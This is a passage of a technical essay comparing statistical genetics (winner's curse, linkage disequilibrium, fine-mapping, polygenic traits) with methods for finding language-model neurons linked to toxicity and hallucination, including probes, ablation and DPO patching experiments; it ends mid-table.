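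Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse*, randomly split UK Biobank participants into two halves of about 166,000 people and scanned each half for variants associated with body mass index. If selection did not exaggerate the estimates, about 50% of the significant variants should have had a smaller estimated effect in the other half. Instead, 71% or 80% did, depending on which half was used to select the variants. So this exaggeration, known as the winner's curse, persists in very large samples, at least for traits that depend on many weak variants.

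Palmer and Pe'er tested whether the formula can account for findings that fail to replicate. They found 332 papers on measurable traits that included replication attempts, of which 100 reported enough data to analyse. These 100 papers covered attempts to replicate 1,652 associations, and 48% succeeded at the 0.05 level. If the effects had been as large as first reported, 90.7% should have succeeded. Correcting for the winner's curse lowered the prediction to 53.8%, which was still too high. They then restricted the comparison to 39 papers that reported the sample size for each variant and whose original and replication samples had similar ancestry. For the 707 associations in these papers, the formula predicted 458 successful replications, and there were 457.

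That agreement is impressive, but it holds only for well-matched and well-reported studies. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Accurate modeling of replication rates in genome-wide association studies*, write that the winner's curse often doesn't fully explain failures to replicate, and they add a term for differences between studies. Similarly, if a unit is scored on Wikipedia comments and then on chatbot conversations, its score might fall because chance inflated the first score or because the unit responds differently to the new kind of text.

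### Candidate genes for depression

The exaggeration is greatest when samples are small and true effects are tiny. Before genome scans became affordable, researchers who studied depression chose candidate genes on biological grounds. The best known is SLC6A4, which codes for a serotonin transporter. One paper, which was cited more than 8,000 times, reported that people with one variant of this gene were more likely to become depressed after stressful events. Studies of this type looked for candidate genes whose effects depend on a person's experiences, and between 2000 and 2009 their median sample was 345 participants. Of the new findings, 96% were statistically significant, but only 27% of the replication attempts were.

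Later genome scans showed that the effects are small. In a scan of about 480,000 people, the variant with the strongest signal had an odds ratio of 1.044. A study would need about 34,100 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, even at the lenient significance threshold of 0.05. With 345 participants, the true effect is 0.28 standard errors, so the estimated log odds ratio would have to be about seven times the true one to be significant.

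In 2019, geneticists tested the 16 most studied candidate variants for depression in samples of between 62,138 and 443,264 people. They used several measures of depression and a threshold that was lenient for so many tests. Only one variant passed, on one measure, with a 1.7% difference in the severity of symptoms. None showed a significant interaction with trauma or hardship. Most of these variants probably had little or no real effect to exaggerate. Selective publication and poor control for ancestry may have contributed to the earlier positive findings, along with the winner's curse. Researchers had a reasonable biological case for the serotonin gene, which made them confident in estimates that were mostly noise.

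### The best of 348,160 uninformative units

The same arithmetic applies to units. Google's model Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers with 10,240 MLP units each, or 348,160 in total. Suppose that none of them carries any information about toxicity and that their activations are independent of one another. With m toxic and n clean sentences, each unit's AUROC then varies around 0.5 with a standard error of

√[(m + n + 1) / (12mn)]

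With 500 toxic and 2,000 clean sentences, the numbers Suau and colleagues used, the standard deviation of a useless unit's score is 0.014. The largest of 348,160 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 4.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 348,160 useless units would score about 0.57. About 174,000 of them would score above 0.5, which matters for methods that damp every unit above that score.

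With a data set of this size, luck cannot explain a score of 0.9, which is 28 standard errors above chance. Luck likewise explained little of the strongest psoriasis association. Scores only slightly above 0.5 deserve the most suspicion, along with any score from a small set of prompts.

Suppose a researcher has written eight prompts that produce the behaviour and eight that don't. There are 12,870 ways to choose which eight of the 16 prompts have the highest activations. For an uninformative unit, all of them are equally likely, and exactly one gives an AUROC of 1. If all 348,160 units were uninformative, an average of 348,160 / 12,870 ≈ 27 would therefore separate the prompts perfectly. This average holds even if the units are correlated, although the number would then vary more from one set of prompts to another. A unit that tracks the behaviour would tie with these 27, so the researcher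 could not identify it from the scores alone.

Flexible analysis exaggerates the top scores further. Ioannidis reanalysed one simulated data set of 250 people, varying which people to exclude, which other variables to adjust for and how to classify five doubtful cases. The odds ratio ranged from 1.48 to 2.88. Someone scoring units has similar choices, such as whether to use the highest or the average activation in a sentence. Trying several options and keeping the one with the highest top score adds another round of selection.

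One could measure the exaggeration directly by comparing each selected unit's score on the texts used to select it with its score on new texts. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They repeated the search for hallucination neurons in Gemma 3 4B, fitting a sparse classifier as Gao and colleagues had done, and tested the classifier on held-out questions. Its AUROC was 0.974 on biomedical questions, 0.811 on general trivia and 0.628 on questions from web searches. The selected neurons therefore carry some information about new questions, but Cavus and colleagues do not report how far the scores of individual neurons fell, so the size of the exaggeration is unknown here.

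They also repeated the selection on five random resamples of the training questions. The average overlap between two selections (the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either) was between 0.45 and 0.69. For two sets of ten neurons, an overlap of 0.45 means about six in common. The selection therefore depends considerably on which questions are sampled. Some of the differences may come from near-identical neurons replacing one another, which would not indicate inflated scores.

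### Held-out texts, shuffled labels and shrinkage

The simplest remedy is to select units on one set of texts and report their scores on another. Luck in the first set doesn't affect the second, so the new scores are not biased upwards. Geneticists are often reluctant to hold back participants, because they find fewer variants with a smaller first sample, but texts are usually much cheaper than participants. However, a researcher who then picks the best units by their held-out scores reintroduces the winner's curse, and needs a third set to get unbiased scores.

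The held-out set also has to be reasonably large. Ioannidis describes a pattern of activity in 70 genes that predicts the course of breast cancer. In the first study its predictions were almost perfect, even in a separate group of 19 patients. In a later group of 307 women, it identified 90% of those with a poor outcome but correctly classified only 40% of the others. Its AUROC in that group was 0.648.

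Shuffling the labels shows whether the best score is higher than luck would produce. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels "toxic" and "clean" to the texts, rescores every unit and notes the highest score, then repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If the real top score is higher than 950 of the shuffled ones, luck is an unlikely explanation. Each text keeps its own activations, which preserves any correlations between units, so the researcher doesn't have to assume the units are independent. With eight prompts of each kind, the highest shuffled score would usually be 1, and no real unit could beat it. Shuffling doesn't correct the size of a score. It also doesn't reveal confounding, because it breaks the link between the labels and capital letters along with every other link.

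Shrinkage methods pull high estimates back towards zero without needing new data. Zöllner and Pritchard's method divides the likelihood of the data by the chance of a significant result, which favours smaller effects. In their simulations, uncorrected estimates were on average 20% too high, and the corrected ones were slightly too low and more spread out. Another approach, empirical Bayes, uses the estimates for all variants together. If z is a variant's estimated effect in standard errors and p(z) is the density of such estimates across the genome, the corrected value is

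z + d/dz log p(z)

If no variant has any effect, p is the standard normal density and the second term is −z, so every estimate shrinks to zero. The more widely the estimates spread beyond what chance would produce, the less they shrink. Suppose the AUROCs of a model's units follow a normal distribution around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and each has a standard error of 0.014. Chance accounts for about 8% of the variance, so a score of 0.60 shrinks only to 0.592.

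Forde and colleagues compared methods for correcting this exaggeration on the UK Biobank data. Methods that treat each variant separately often corrected too much, and in five of six data sets at least one of them gave worse estimates than no correction. A method that simulates new estimates to measure how much the highest ones fall reduced the mean squared error by about 40% for height and body mass index. All the methods failed on one diabetes data set, where the significant variants amounted to only one or two independent signals. Forde and colleagues suggest having at least 30 independent signals before relying on the better methods. For units in a language model, measuring the scores again on new texts is probably safer than correcting them with a formula.

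### Picking the largest causal effects

The winner's curse also affects experiments that intervene on units. Clinical trials assign treatments at random, so they measure causal effects, but Ioannidis notes that trials stopped early because of impressive results tend to overstate the benefit. Ablation experiments also tend to overstate effects when researchers test many units and report the largest results. Researchers can calculate the change in the model's output scores almost exactly for a given prompt, but the choice of prompts adds uncertainty because a unit may matter more on those prompts than on others.

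Suppose a researcher ablates all 348,160 units on 20 prompts, and each unit's effect on the behaviour measure M varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1. Each unit's average effect then has a standard error of 0.22. Even if every unit's true average effect were zero, the largest measured fall in M would be about 1.0, over three times the effect of unit B in the earlier example. This is close to a worst case, because the effects of most units probably vary much less. Repeating the ablation on new prompts corrects the exaggeration and takes little compute, because only the selected units need retesting. The same applies to attribution scores.

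Collecting more texts also almost eliminates the winner's curse. With 50,000 toxic and 200,000 clean sentences, the best of the uninformative units would score only about 0.507. But even when the ranking is precise and stable, the highest-ranked units may not be the ones that cause the behaviour. Unit A would still have an AUROC of 0.92 and a tiny output weight, however many sentences the researcher added.

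## What happens to the ranking when units are correlated?

Many units in a language model respond to the same texts, so their activations rise and fall together. A unit that contributes nothing to a behaviour can rank highly because its activation tracks that of a unit that does contribute. Collecting more text doesn't help, because the correlation isn't due to sampling error.

### Marginal associations and joint effects

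Suppose a researcher standardises each unit's activation x_j and the behaviour y, rescaling them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the behaviour is a linear outcome of the activations:

y = b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2 + … + b_n x_n + noise

Here b_j is the joint effect of unit j, the change in y when x_j rises by one standard deviation and all the other units stay as they are. The marginal association m_j is the correlation between x_j and y. To relate the two, multiply both sides by x_j and average over texts. The average of x_j x_k is r_jk, the correlation between the two units, and the noise drops out if it is unrelated to the activations. This leaves

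m_j = r_j1 b_1 + r_j2 b_2 + … + r_jn b_n

or m = Rb for all the units at once, where R is the matrix of correlations. Each unit's marginal association therefore mixes its own effect with the effects of every unit correlated with it.

The identity applies to discrimination scores because ranking units by their correlation with a toxic-or-clean label gives the same order as ranking them by Cohen's d. With equal numbers of toxic and clean texts, the correlation is m = d / √(d² + 4).

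Suppose one unit has a joint effect of 0.5, and a second unit has no effect but has a correlation of 0.9 with the first. The second unit's marginal association is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, almost as high as the 0.5 of the unit that causes the behaviour.

A unit without any effect can even come first. Suppose one unit promotes insults and another promotes threats. They are independent of each other, and each has a joint effect of 0.3. A third unit responds to hostile conversation in general and has a correlation of 0.7 with each of them, but it has no effect on the output. Its marginal association is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, so it outranks both causes. If the activations are normally distributed, the two examples give these scores:

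| Unit | Joint effect | Marginal association | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cause | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Unit correlated 0.9 with it | 0 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Each of two independent causes | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Unit correlated 0.7 with both | 0 | 0.42 | 0.74 |

Correlation can also make a unit that causes the behaviour appear unrelated to it. If two units have a correlation of 0.6 and joint effects of 0.5 and −0.3, the second has a marginal association of 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0, and its AUROC is 0.5.

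In principle, one can recover the joint effects by inverting the matrix, b = R⁻¹m, but strong correlations make the result very sensitive to small errors. Suppose the correlation in the first example were 0.99, so that the true marginal associations were 0.500 and 0.495. If the researcher measured both as 0.500, the formula would give each unit a joint effect of 0.25. An error of that size is ordinary with 500 texts. With 348,160 units and a few thousand texts, the matrix has no inverse and infinitely many sets of joint effects fit the data equally well, so the researcher has to add an assumption, usually that most of the effects are zero.

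### Linkage disequilibrium and fine-mapping

Chromosomes pass from parent to child in long stretches, so people usually inherit neighbouring variants together. Geneticists call the resulting correlation linkage disequilibrium. According to *Functional genomics in autoimmune diseases*, the correlated region around a disease association can extend over hundreds of thousands of DNA letters and contain several genes.

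In 2015, geneticists compared 14,277 people with multiple sclerosis and 23,605 healthy people, and found dozens of variants around the gene IFI30 that were significantly associated with the disease. Variants more strongly correlated with one that alters the IFI30 protein had stronger associations with the disease, as m = Rb predicts when there is a single cause. Researchers had attributed the signal in earlier scans to a variant in a neighbouring gene with no known role in immunity. The geneticists estimated that the IFI30 variant was about ten times more likely than that one to be the cause.

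They also examined 636 associations with 21 autoimmune diseases, and estimated that the variant originally reported for each had, on average, only a 5% chance of being causal. One reason is that many scans tested only a fraction of the variants in each region, and may not have included the causal one. *A catalog of GWAS fine-mapping efforts in autoimmune disease* describes a simulated scan of 50,000 people in which the top variant was causal only 70% of the time, even with a fairly large effect and unusually short correlated regions. Someone who scores every unit in a model has no untested candidates, so 5% is probably too pessimistic for language models.

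In fine-mapping, geneticists try to determine which of several correlated genetic variants affect a trait. Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *A simple new approach to variable selection in regression*, illustrate the difficulty with an example of four variants, of which only 1 and 4 affect the trait. Variants 1 and 2 are identical in everyone studied, and so are 3 and 4. No amount of data can show whether 1 or 2 is responsible, but enough data can show that at least one of them is, and likewise for 3 and 4. The lasso, a regression with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero, selects a single best combination of variants. It might select 2 and 3, which are both wrong, without indicating that the choice was arbitrary.

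Wang and colleagues' method would instead give two credible sets, {1, 2} and {3, 4}. A 95% credible set is a group of variants with at least a 95% probability of containing one that affects the trait. Each variant also gets a posterior inclusion probability, the probability that its joint effect is not zero, which here is about 0.5 for all four. The sets show that 1 and 2 are alternatives to each other, which the probabilities alone would not.

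The method, SuSiE ("sum of single effects"), starts from the simple case in which exactly one variant has an effect. It tests each variant separately, as an ordinary scan does, and converts the results into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose two variants have estimated effects of 8.0 and 7.8 standard errors, and both were equally likely beforehand to be the cause. If the method allows for a wide range of effect sizes, the first is now about e^((8.0² − 7.8²)/2) ≈ 4.9 times as likely as the second. With no other candidates, the probabilities are 83% and 17%, whereas a ranking would only put one above the other. To form the credible set, the method adds variants from most to least probable until the total reaches 95%.

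SuSiE handles several causes by modelling the trait as a sum of such single effects. It estimates each effect in turn by subtracting the current estimates of all the others from the trait and fitting the effect to what is left. It repeats this until the estimates settle, so later results can overturn an early choice.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data on 1,000 variants, two of which had effects. As in the example of insults and threats, the variant with the strongest marginal association had no effect but was correlated with both causes. After one round, SuSiE produced a credible set that contained this variant but neither cause. After ten rounds, it had two sets, one with three variants and the other with 37. Each set contained one of the causes, and neither contained the misleading variant.

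The method misses a larger share of causes when there are more of them. In simulations with one cause, 99% of causes ended up in a credible set, but with five causes only 37% did, partly because each cause then had a smaller effect. At least 90% of the credible sets still contained a real cause. Results on real diseases also vary. *Methods for statistical fine-mapping and their applications to auto-immune diseases* lists seven regions associated with psoriasis in which fine-mapping pointed to a single variant. For ankylosing spondylitis, a disease of the spine, fine-mapping did not produce a small credible set in any region.

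### Selecting hallucination neurons

Gao and colleagues had the same problem with far more candidates when they looked for neurons associated with hallucination. They asked six language models trivia questions from the TriviaQA data set, ten times each. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions it always answered correctly and 1,000 it always answered incorrectly.

For every neuron, they divided the length of a_j w_j, the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream, by the length of the layer's whole output, then averaged this ratio over the tokens that state the answer. Unlike an AUROC calculated from activations, this measure accounts for the size of the output vector. But it ignores the vector's direction, so a neuron that promotes a false answer can get the same value as one that works against it.

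They then fitted the sparse classifier, or sparse probe, described earlier. Training minimised the classifier's errors plus a penalty λ(|θ_1| + |θ_2| + …), where θ_j is the weight of neuron j. They called the neurons with positive weights "H-Neurons". In Gemma 3 4B, the classifier used about 35 of the 348,160 neurons and detected hallucinations on trivia questions with 76.9% accuracy. A classifier using the same number of random neurons reached 62.0%, where guessing would give 50%, so information about hallucination is fairly widespread. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that even small random sets of neurons carried information about whether a sentence was grammatical, though selected sets carried more.

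The penalty makes the selection partly arbitrary when neurons are correlated. Suppose two neurons are identical and the best fit requires a total weight of 1 on them. Giving each a weight of 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and giving all the weight to one of them also adds a penalty of 1. Both solutions fit the data equally well, so the choice depends on details of the fitting procedure. If the neurons are nearly identical, a few unusual questions can determine the choice. With a penalty on the squared weights, an equal split adds only 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, compared with 1 for using a single neuron, so the weight is split equally.

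So although a classifier can detect hallucination from fewer than one neuron in a thousand, the model may use more than that when it hallucinates.

### Five diagnostics

Cavus and colleagues proposed five checks for claims of this kind and applied them to Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. Three of the checks concern the selection itself, and gave these results for Gemma 3 4B:

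| Check | Warning sign | Trivia | Biomedical questions | Web searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons correlated above 0.7 with an unselected one | Over about 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Average overlap between selections from resampled data | Below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Selected neurons also at the top of a classifier with a squared penalty | Below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

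Nineteen of the 22 selected neurons had a close substitute that the classifier had left out. Searching 348,160 neurons will always turn up some chance matches, but with 50 or more examples a correlation of 0.7 would almost never arise by chance. Cavus and colleagues give no comparable figure for random neurons, so perhaps most neurons in the model have such a substitute. The selected neurons would then still be replaceable, but we would learn little from the result about hallucination in particular.

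Correlated neurons could also explain the low agreement in the last row. With a squared penalty, a neuron with nine near-copies gets about a tenth of the group's weight and can rank below a less informative neuron that has no copies. Disagreement between the two rankings is therefore a sign of correlation, not a reason to prefer either ranking.

Another check is to compare the neurons selected from different data sets. Trivia and biomedical questions shared four neurons, far more than expected by chance. Trivia and web searches shared one, and biomedical questions and web searches shared none. Even so, the classifier trained on web searches distinguished true from false biomedical answers with an AUROC of 0.809, so different neurons can evidently carry much of the same signal.

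Neurons that are interchangeable on one kind of text may not be interchangeable on another. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained such classifiers on five models in six domains, including law, finance, moral judgement and computer code. The classifiers' average AUROC was 0.783 on the domain they were trained on and 0.563 on the others. In one model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgements, so it was usually wrong about which answers were mistaken. These domains differ from each other more than the three sets of factual questions do. In several of the tasks, the model has to choose a label, so "hallucination" there covers any wrong choice.

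Vaddi and Vaddi also repeated each selection with five random seeds and found an average overlap of 0.467. They say this moderate agreement confirms that the neurons reflect a genuine signal. The signal may well be genuine, but the overlap is no higher than for the trivia questions in the table above.

Repeating the selection many times and keeping only the neurons that come up often can make it more stable. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, did this for invented references in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They fitted the classifier to 20 random half-samples using the elastic net, which combines the absolute and squared penalties and encourages the classifier to select correlated neurons together. They kept neurons that had positive weights and were selected in more than 60% of the half-samples. This left between 30 and 224 of about 1.77 million neurons for each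 part of a reference, such as the title or the authors. When they shuffled the labels, no neuron passed.

This guards against neurons selected by chance, but it can miss correlated causes. If three neurons are near-copies and each selection includes only one, each will be selected about a third of the time and none will pass. Wang and colleagues point out that methods of this type may find nothing when variables are very highly correlated. Including the squared penalty reduces the problem because it makes the classifier more likely to keep all three.

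### What happened when researchers silenced the neurons

The remaining check is an intervention. Cavus and colleagues silenced the selected neurons, doubled their activations, and compared the results with random neurons from the same layers. They used 500 questions per condition and five random seeds. The models gave these percentages of correct answers:

| Model and questions | Unchanged | Selected neurons silenced | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
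|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 49.6 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 48.6 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

Silencing the neurons lowered accuracy on trivia by 2.4 percentage points, and silencing random neurons lowered it by 1.4, a difference of five answers in every 500. If the neurons caused false answers, one might expect silencing them to raise accuracy.

Cavus and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons have a significant effect beyond that of random ones. But their significance test compares the silenced model with the unchanged model, and they report no test against random neurons. In MedGemma, silencing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while silencing random neurons raised it by 1.8 points. If silencing an arbitrary set of neurons can shift accuracy that much, the 0.9-point fall is weak evidence that the selected set is special.

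Accuracy is also a poor measure of hallucination because the scoring counts a refusal to answer as incorrect. If silencing the neurons made the model say "I don't know" more often, both when it would have been right and when it would have been wrong, accuracy would fall even though the model gave fewer false answers. This would fit Gao and colleagues' view that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply with the user. Separate counts of correct answers, false answers and refusals would show whether this happened.

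General damage to the model would also lower accuracy, and Cavus and colleagues note that they did not test the model's other abilities. Alternatively, the neurons might help the model retrieve facts it has learned only weakly. They would then be most active on questions the model tends to get wrong, and silencing them would lower its accuracy.

The results do not refute Gao and colleagues, whose scaling experiment measured the models' compliance. Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor in all four tests, although not always steadily. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, agreement with a user's unfounded doubts rose and then fell. Cavus and colleagues ran none of these tests and selected only nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B.

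But Gao and colleagues used random neurons only as a control for detection, and describe no such control for the scaling. Compliance rose consistently across several tests, so noise alone is an unlikely explanation. Damage to the model is harder to rule out, since a model that has partly lost its training to refuse would also become more compliant. Gao and colleagues also chose the strength of the penalty partly by how well the model answered trivia questions with the selected neurons silenced. This favours sets of neurons that can be silenced without lowering accuracy, so good performance on those questions afterwards would not be independent evidence about what the neurons do.

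Vaddi and Vaddi silenced the selected neurons in three models and tested them on 200 new questions in each domain. The rate of wrong answers rose by 0.19 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Tripling the neurons' activations had even less effect, and scaling random neurons as a control changed almost nothing. They conclude that the selected neurons signal hallucination but can't be used to control it, at least in such small numbers. They suggest that other neurons redundantly carry the same tendency.

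That explanation is plausible for a sparse probe, which tends to select one neuron from each correlated group and leave the rest active. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) compares a sparse probe with a ranking by AUROC for finding neurons that signal AI-written text in BERT, an older transformer. The two methods selected largely different neurons. For text from four of the AI generators, ablating the 58 to 74 neurons from the sparse probe lowered performance by at most 0.11 percentage points, while ablating the 238 to 784 neurons with extreme AUROCs lowered it by 0.52 to 6.90 points. Ablating the second set may have done more damage because it included whole groups of near-copies, or simply because it included more neurons.

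Chen and colleagues found that silencing the neurons for titles raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, and silencing the neurons for authors raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%. Amplifying the neurons fourfold lowered accuracy on all five parts of a reference, with titles falling to 4.7%. However, silencing the relevant neurons lowered accuracy for years and venues. Each condition covered only about 100 references.

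The control result is also puzzling, because silencing random neurons reduced correct titles by 16 points, to 59.9%, although they were a tiny fraction of the model. Silencing the selected neurons gave better results than silencing random ones on four of the five parts, with a p-value of 0.062. With only five comparisons, this test cannot give a p-value below 0.031. The improvement for titles and authors is the best evidence so far that some neurons chosen by a sparse probe contribute to false statements, but the experiment needs repeating on more references.

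"Hallucination neurons" is a reasonable name for neurons that help a classifier recognise false answers. There is some evidence that these neurons also cause hallucinations in citations, but little evidence that they do so in answers to trivia questions.

### Where the comparison with genetics breaks down

A person's genome is fixed at conception, so a disease cannot change which variants the person inherited. Variants at different positions also do not switch each other on or off. In a language model, however, activations depend on the prompt, and units in early layers influence units in later ones.

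Suppose an early unit affects a behaviour only by raising the activation of a later unit. The correlation between the two is 0.9, and the later unit has a joint effect of 0.5. The early unit then has a marginal association of 0.45 but a joint effect of 0, because changing it makes no difference if the later unit stays fixed. These numbers are the same as in the first example above, in which the second unit had no effect at all. No regression on these activations can distinguish the two cases, and fine-mapping would discard the unit with no joint effect in both. Ablation would distinguish them, because ablating the early unit would lower the later unit's activation and weaken the behaviour, while ablating the second unit in the first example would leave the behaviour unchanged.

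Correlations between units also depend on the texts. A unit that responds to insults and one that responds to capitals may be almost perfectly correlated on angry website comments and uncorrelated on formal letters. A researcher can weaken this correlation by writing insults in lower case and compliments in capitals. Geneticists, who can only study existing people, can weaken linkage disequilibrium to some extent by choosing more diverse populations.

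Finally, several correlated units may all be causes. Genetic fine-mapping usually assumes that only a few variants in a region affect the trait, so a credible set of ten near-identical variants normally contains ten candidates for one cause. In a language model, ten near-identical units may all write the same thing to the residual stream. If their contributions add up, each is responsible for a tenth of the effect, and silencing only the highest-scoring one would leave nine tenths of it in place.

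## Is a behaviour carried by a few units or by many small contributions?

A developer who damps the 100 highest-scoring units assumes that those units account for most of the behaviour. This can be wrong even if all 100 help cause it, because thousands of lower-scoring units may each contribute a little. Similarly, geneticists found that thousands of variants contribute to a typical common trait, where they had once expected a handful.

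### Twelve thousand variants for height

In 1999, geneticists who had studied siblings with autism concluded that many positions in the genome, perhaps 15 or more, must contribute to the condition. Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017) write in *An expanded view of complex traits* that this number seemed strikingly high at the time but now seems quaintly low. Geneticists call a trait polygenic if it depends on very many variants, each with a small effect.

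Height is the best-studied example. Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022), in *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, combined 281 studies of up to 5.4 million people and found 12,111 variants with largely independent associations with height. They also compared scans of different sizes in people of European ancestry:

| People in the scan | Significant variants | Share of the genome close to one |
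|---|---|---|
| 130,010 | 240 | 0.5% |
| 241,724 | 633 | 1.4% |
| 695,648 | 2,794 | 5.8% |
| 2,502,262 | 7,020 | 13.6% |
| 4,080,687 | 9,863 | 18.4% |

The number of significant variants therefore depends heavily on the size of the scan, and stopping at 240 would have given a misleading picture of how height is inherited. Of the full 12,111 variants, 2,191 reached significance only when the analysis accounted for correlated neighbours.

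Researchers predict a person's height by multiplying the number of copies of each genetic variant by its estimated effect and adding up the results. This polygenic score accounted for about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, nearly as much as the average height of a person's parents (44%). Each variant accounted for about 0.003% on average.

The regions around the 12,111 variants cover 21% of the genome. In people of European ancestry, they contain nearly all the variation in height that common variants can explain. When Yengo and colleagues tested matched random variants instead, the regions around them contained only 27% of it. So height has many genetic causes, but they are not spread evenly over the genome.

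Many more variants have effects too small for a scan to detect individually. Boyle and colleagues analysed an earlier scan in which the significant variants were associated with a median difference in height of 1.43 mm. The median variant in the whole genome was associated with a difference of 0.14 mm, much of it due to correlation with nearby variants that affect height. They estimate that more than 100,000 variants affect height.

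### How thousands of weak signals add up

A sum of many units can predict well even if no single unit does. Suppose 10,000 independent units each have a Cohen's d of 0.02, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.506. If we rescale each unit's activation to a standard deviation of 1 and add the results, the toxic and clean averages of the sum differ by 10,000 × 0.02 = 200. The variances also add, so the sum's standard deviation is √10,000 = 100. The sum therefore has a d of 2 and an AUROC of 0.92, as high as unit A's in the earlier example. In general, adding n independent units that each have an effect size of d gives a sum with an effect size of d√n. Leaving out any one of the 10,000 units lowers the sum's d from 2 to 1.9999.

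Ranking the units is of little use here. With 500 toxic and 2,000 clean sentences, each unit's AUROC has a standard error of 0.014, while its true AUROC is only 0.006 above chance. All the units are equally good, so their order is pure luck. Adding up the top 100 gives an AUROC of 0.56 on new texts. Weighting all 10,000 by their estimated d gives about 0.70, although most of those estimates are poor.

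Yengo and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind in human height. Among Europeans, a score based on about 1.1 million genetic variants, most of them not statistically significant, accounted for 44.7% of the variation in height, compared with about 40% for the significant variants alone.

The arithmetic for causes is similar. If each of the 10,000 units adds 0.001 to the behaviour measure M, they add 10 in total, and silencing any 100 of them lowers M by only 0.1. An experiment could easily miss that drop, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the 100 units do nothing.

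A score can also predict well even if many of its variants aren't causal. The height score based on the 12,111 variants accounted for only about 10% of the variation in height among people of mainly African ancestry. Yengo and colleagues estimate that differences in linkage disequilibrium and variant frequency explain up to 84% of this loss of accuracy. Many variants in the score probably predict height because they are correlated with causal variants nearby. These correlations differ between populations, just as correlations between units differ between kinds of text.

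### Core and peripheral genes

Boyle and colleagues proposed the omnigenic model to explain why so many variants affect one trait. In this model, a modest number of core genes affect the trait directly. But genes regulate one another through dense networks, so almost any gene active in the relevant tissue has some influence on a core gene. Each of these peripheral genes has a small, indirect effect, but there are so many of them that they account for most of the heritable variation. Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019) later formalised the model in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance*.

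Boyle and colleagues based the proposal on where the associations lie. In schizophrenia, variants near genes active in the brain contributed substantially to heritability, while variants near genes specific to other tissues contributed little or nothing. But within the brain, genes with an obvious role in the nervous system were only modestly over-represented. The category that contributed most, genes whose proteins bind to other proteins, was simply the largest.

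In 2018, Wray and colleagues objected to the assumption that a disease has a limited number of core genes. Statistical geneticists usually describe common diseases in terms of liability, an underlying level of risk to which each variant adds a little. On this view, a disease need not have a small core of genes, and two patients may have reached the same liability through largely different variants. Many readers took the omnigenic model as a reason to study gene networks in particular cell types, whereas Wray and colleagues thought larger samples were the priority.

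Evidence from simpler traits supports part of each view. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* reports that even the level of a single molecule, urate, can be hugely polygenic. So a trait can be polygenic without combining several processes, such as the effects of blood lipids, body fat and insulin-producing cells in diabetes. The paper also identifies core genes, so a core can exist and still explain only a small part of the variation. We can't infer from this whether schizophrenia has a small core too.

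In a language model, a core unit might directly make an insult more likely, while peripheral units slightly alter the activations of core units. The output weight w_j · g includes both kinds of effect, so it measures the size of a unit's influence but not how direct it is.

Boyle and colleagues also expect that mutations disabling a core gene tend to have the strongest effects on disease. Common variants usually change a gene's activity only slightly, so a gene can explain little of the variation between people and still strongly affect disease when it stops working. Similarly, a unit may account for little of the difference between two versions of a model even if silencing it would change the behaviour a great deal.

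### How preference training reduces toxicity

The most detailed evidence on toxicity comes from research on direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that makes a model favour some responses over others. Each training example consists of a prompt, a preferred continuation y₊ and a rejected continuation y₋. For any continuation y, let r(y) be the logarithm of its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the original model. DPO minimises

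−log σ(β [r(y₊) − r(y₋)])

where β is a positive constant and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start both values of r are zero, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of a polite continuation and halves that of a toxic one, the difference in r is log 4, and with β = 1 the loss falls to 0.22. The formula does not specify which units should change to achieve this.

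Lee and colleagues (2024) concluded that DPO makes GPT-2 Medium less toxic by reducing the activations of a few toxic units. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation on the same model and three larger ones.

Yang and colleagues first trained a probe to distinguish toxic from non-toxic comments using the final layer's residual stream. The probe's weights define a direction in the stream, and subtracting this direction made the models less toxic. The researchers then selected the 256 MLP units whose output vectors were most closely aligned with the direction. Unlike a discrimination score, this selection depends on what a unit adds to the stream, so it should be better at finding units that promote toxicity.

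For the patching experiment, they took the model from before DPO, set the 256 units to their average activations after DPO, and left the other units alone. The model then continued 1,199 prompts designed to elicit very toxic text, and a separate classifier rated the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 1. If DPO worked mainly through these units, patching them should have reduced toxicity about as much as DPO did.

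It did not. In Llama 3.1 8B, DPO lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241, but patching the 256 units lowered it only to 0.488. The next table gives the share of DPO's reduction that each patch recovered, calculated from the toxicity scores:

| Model | 256 most toxic-aligned units | Toxic-aligned units with positive activations | All four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 24% | 41% | 121% |
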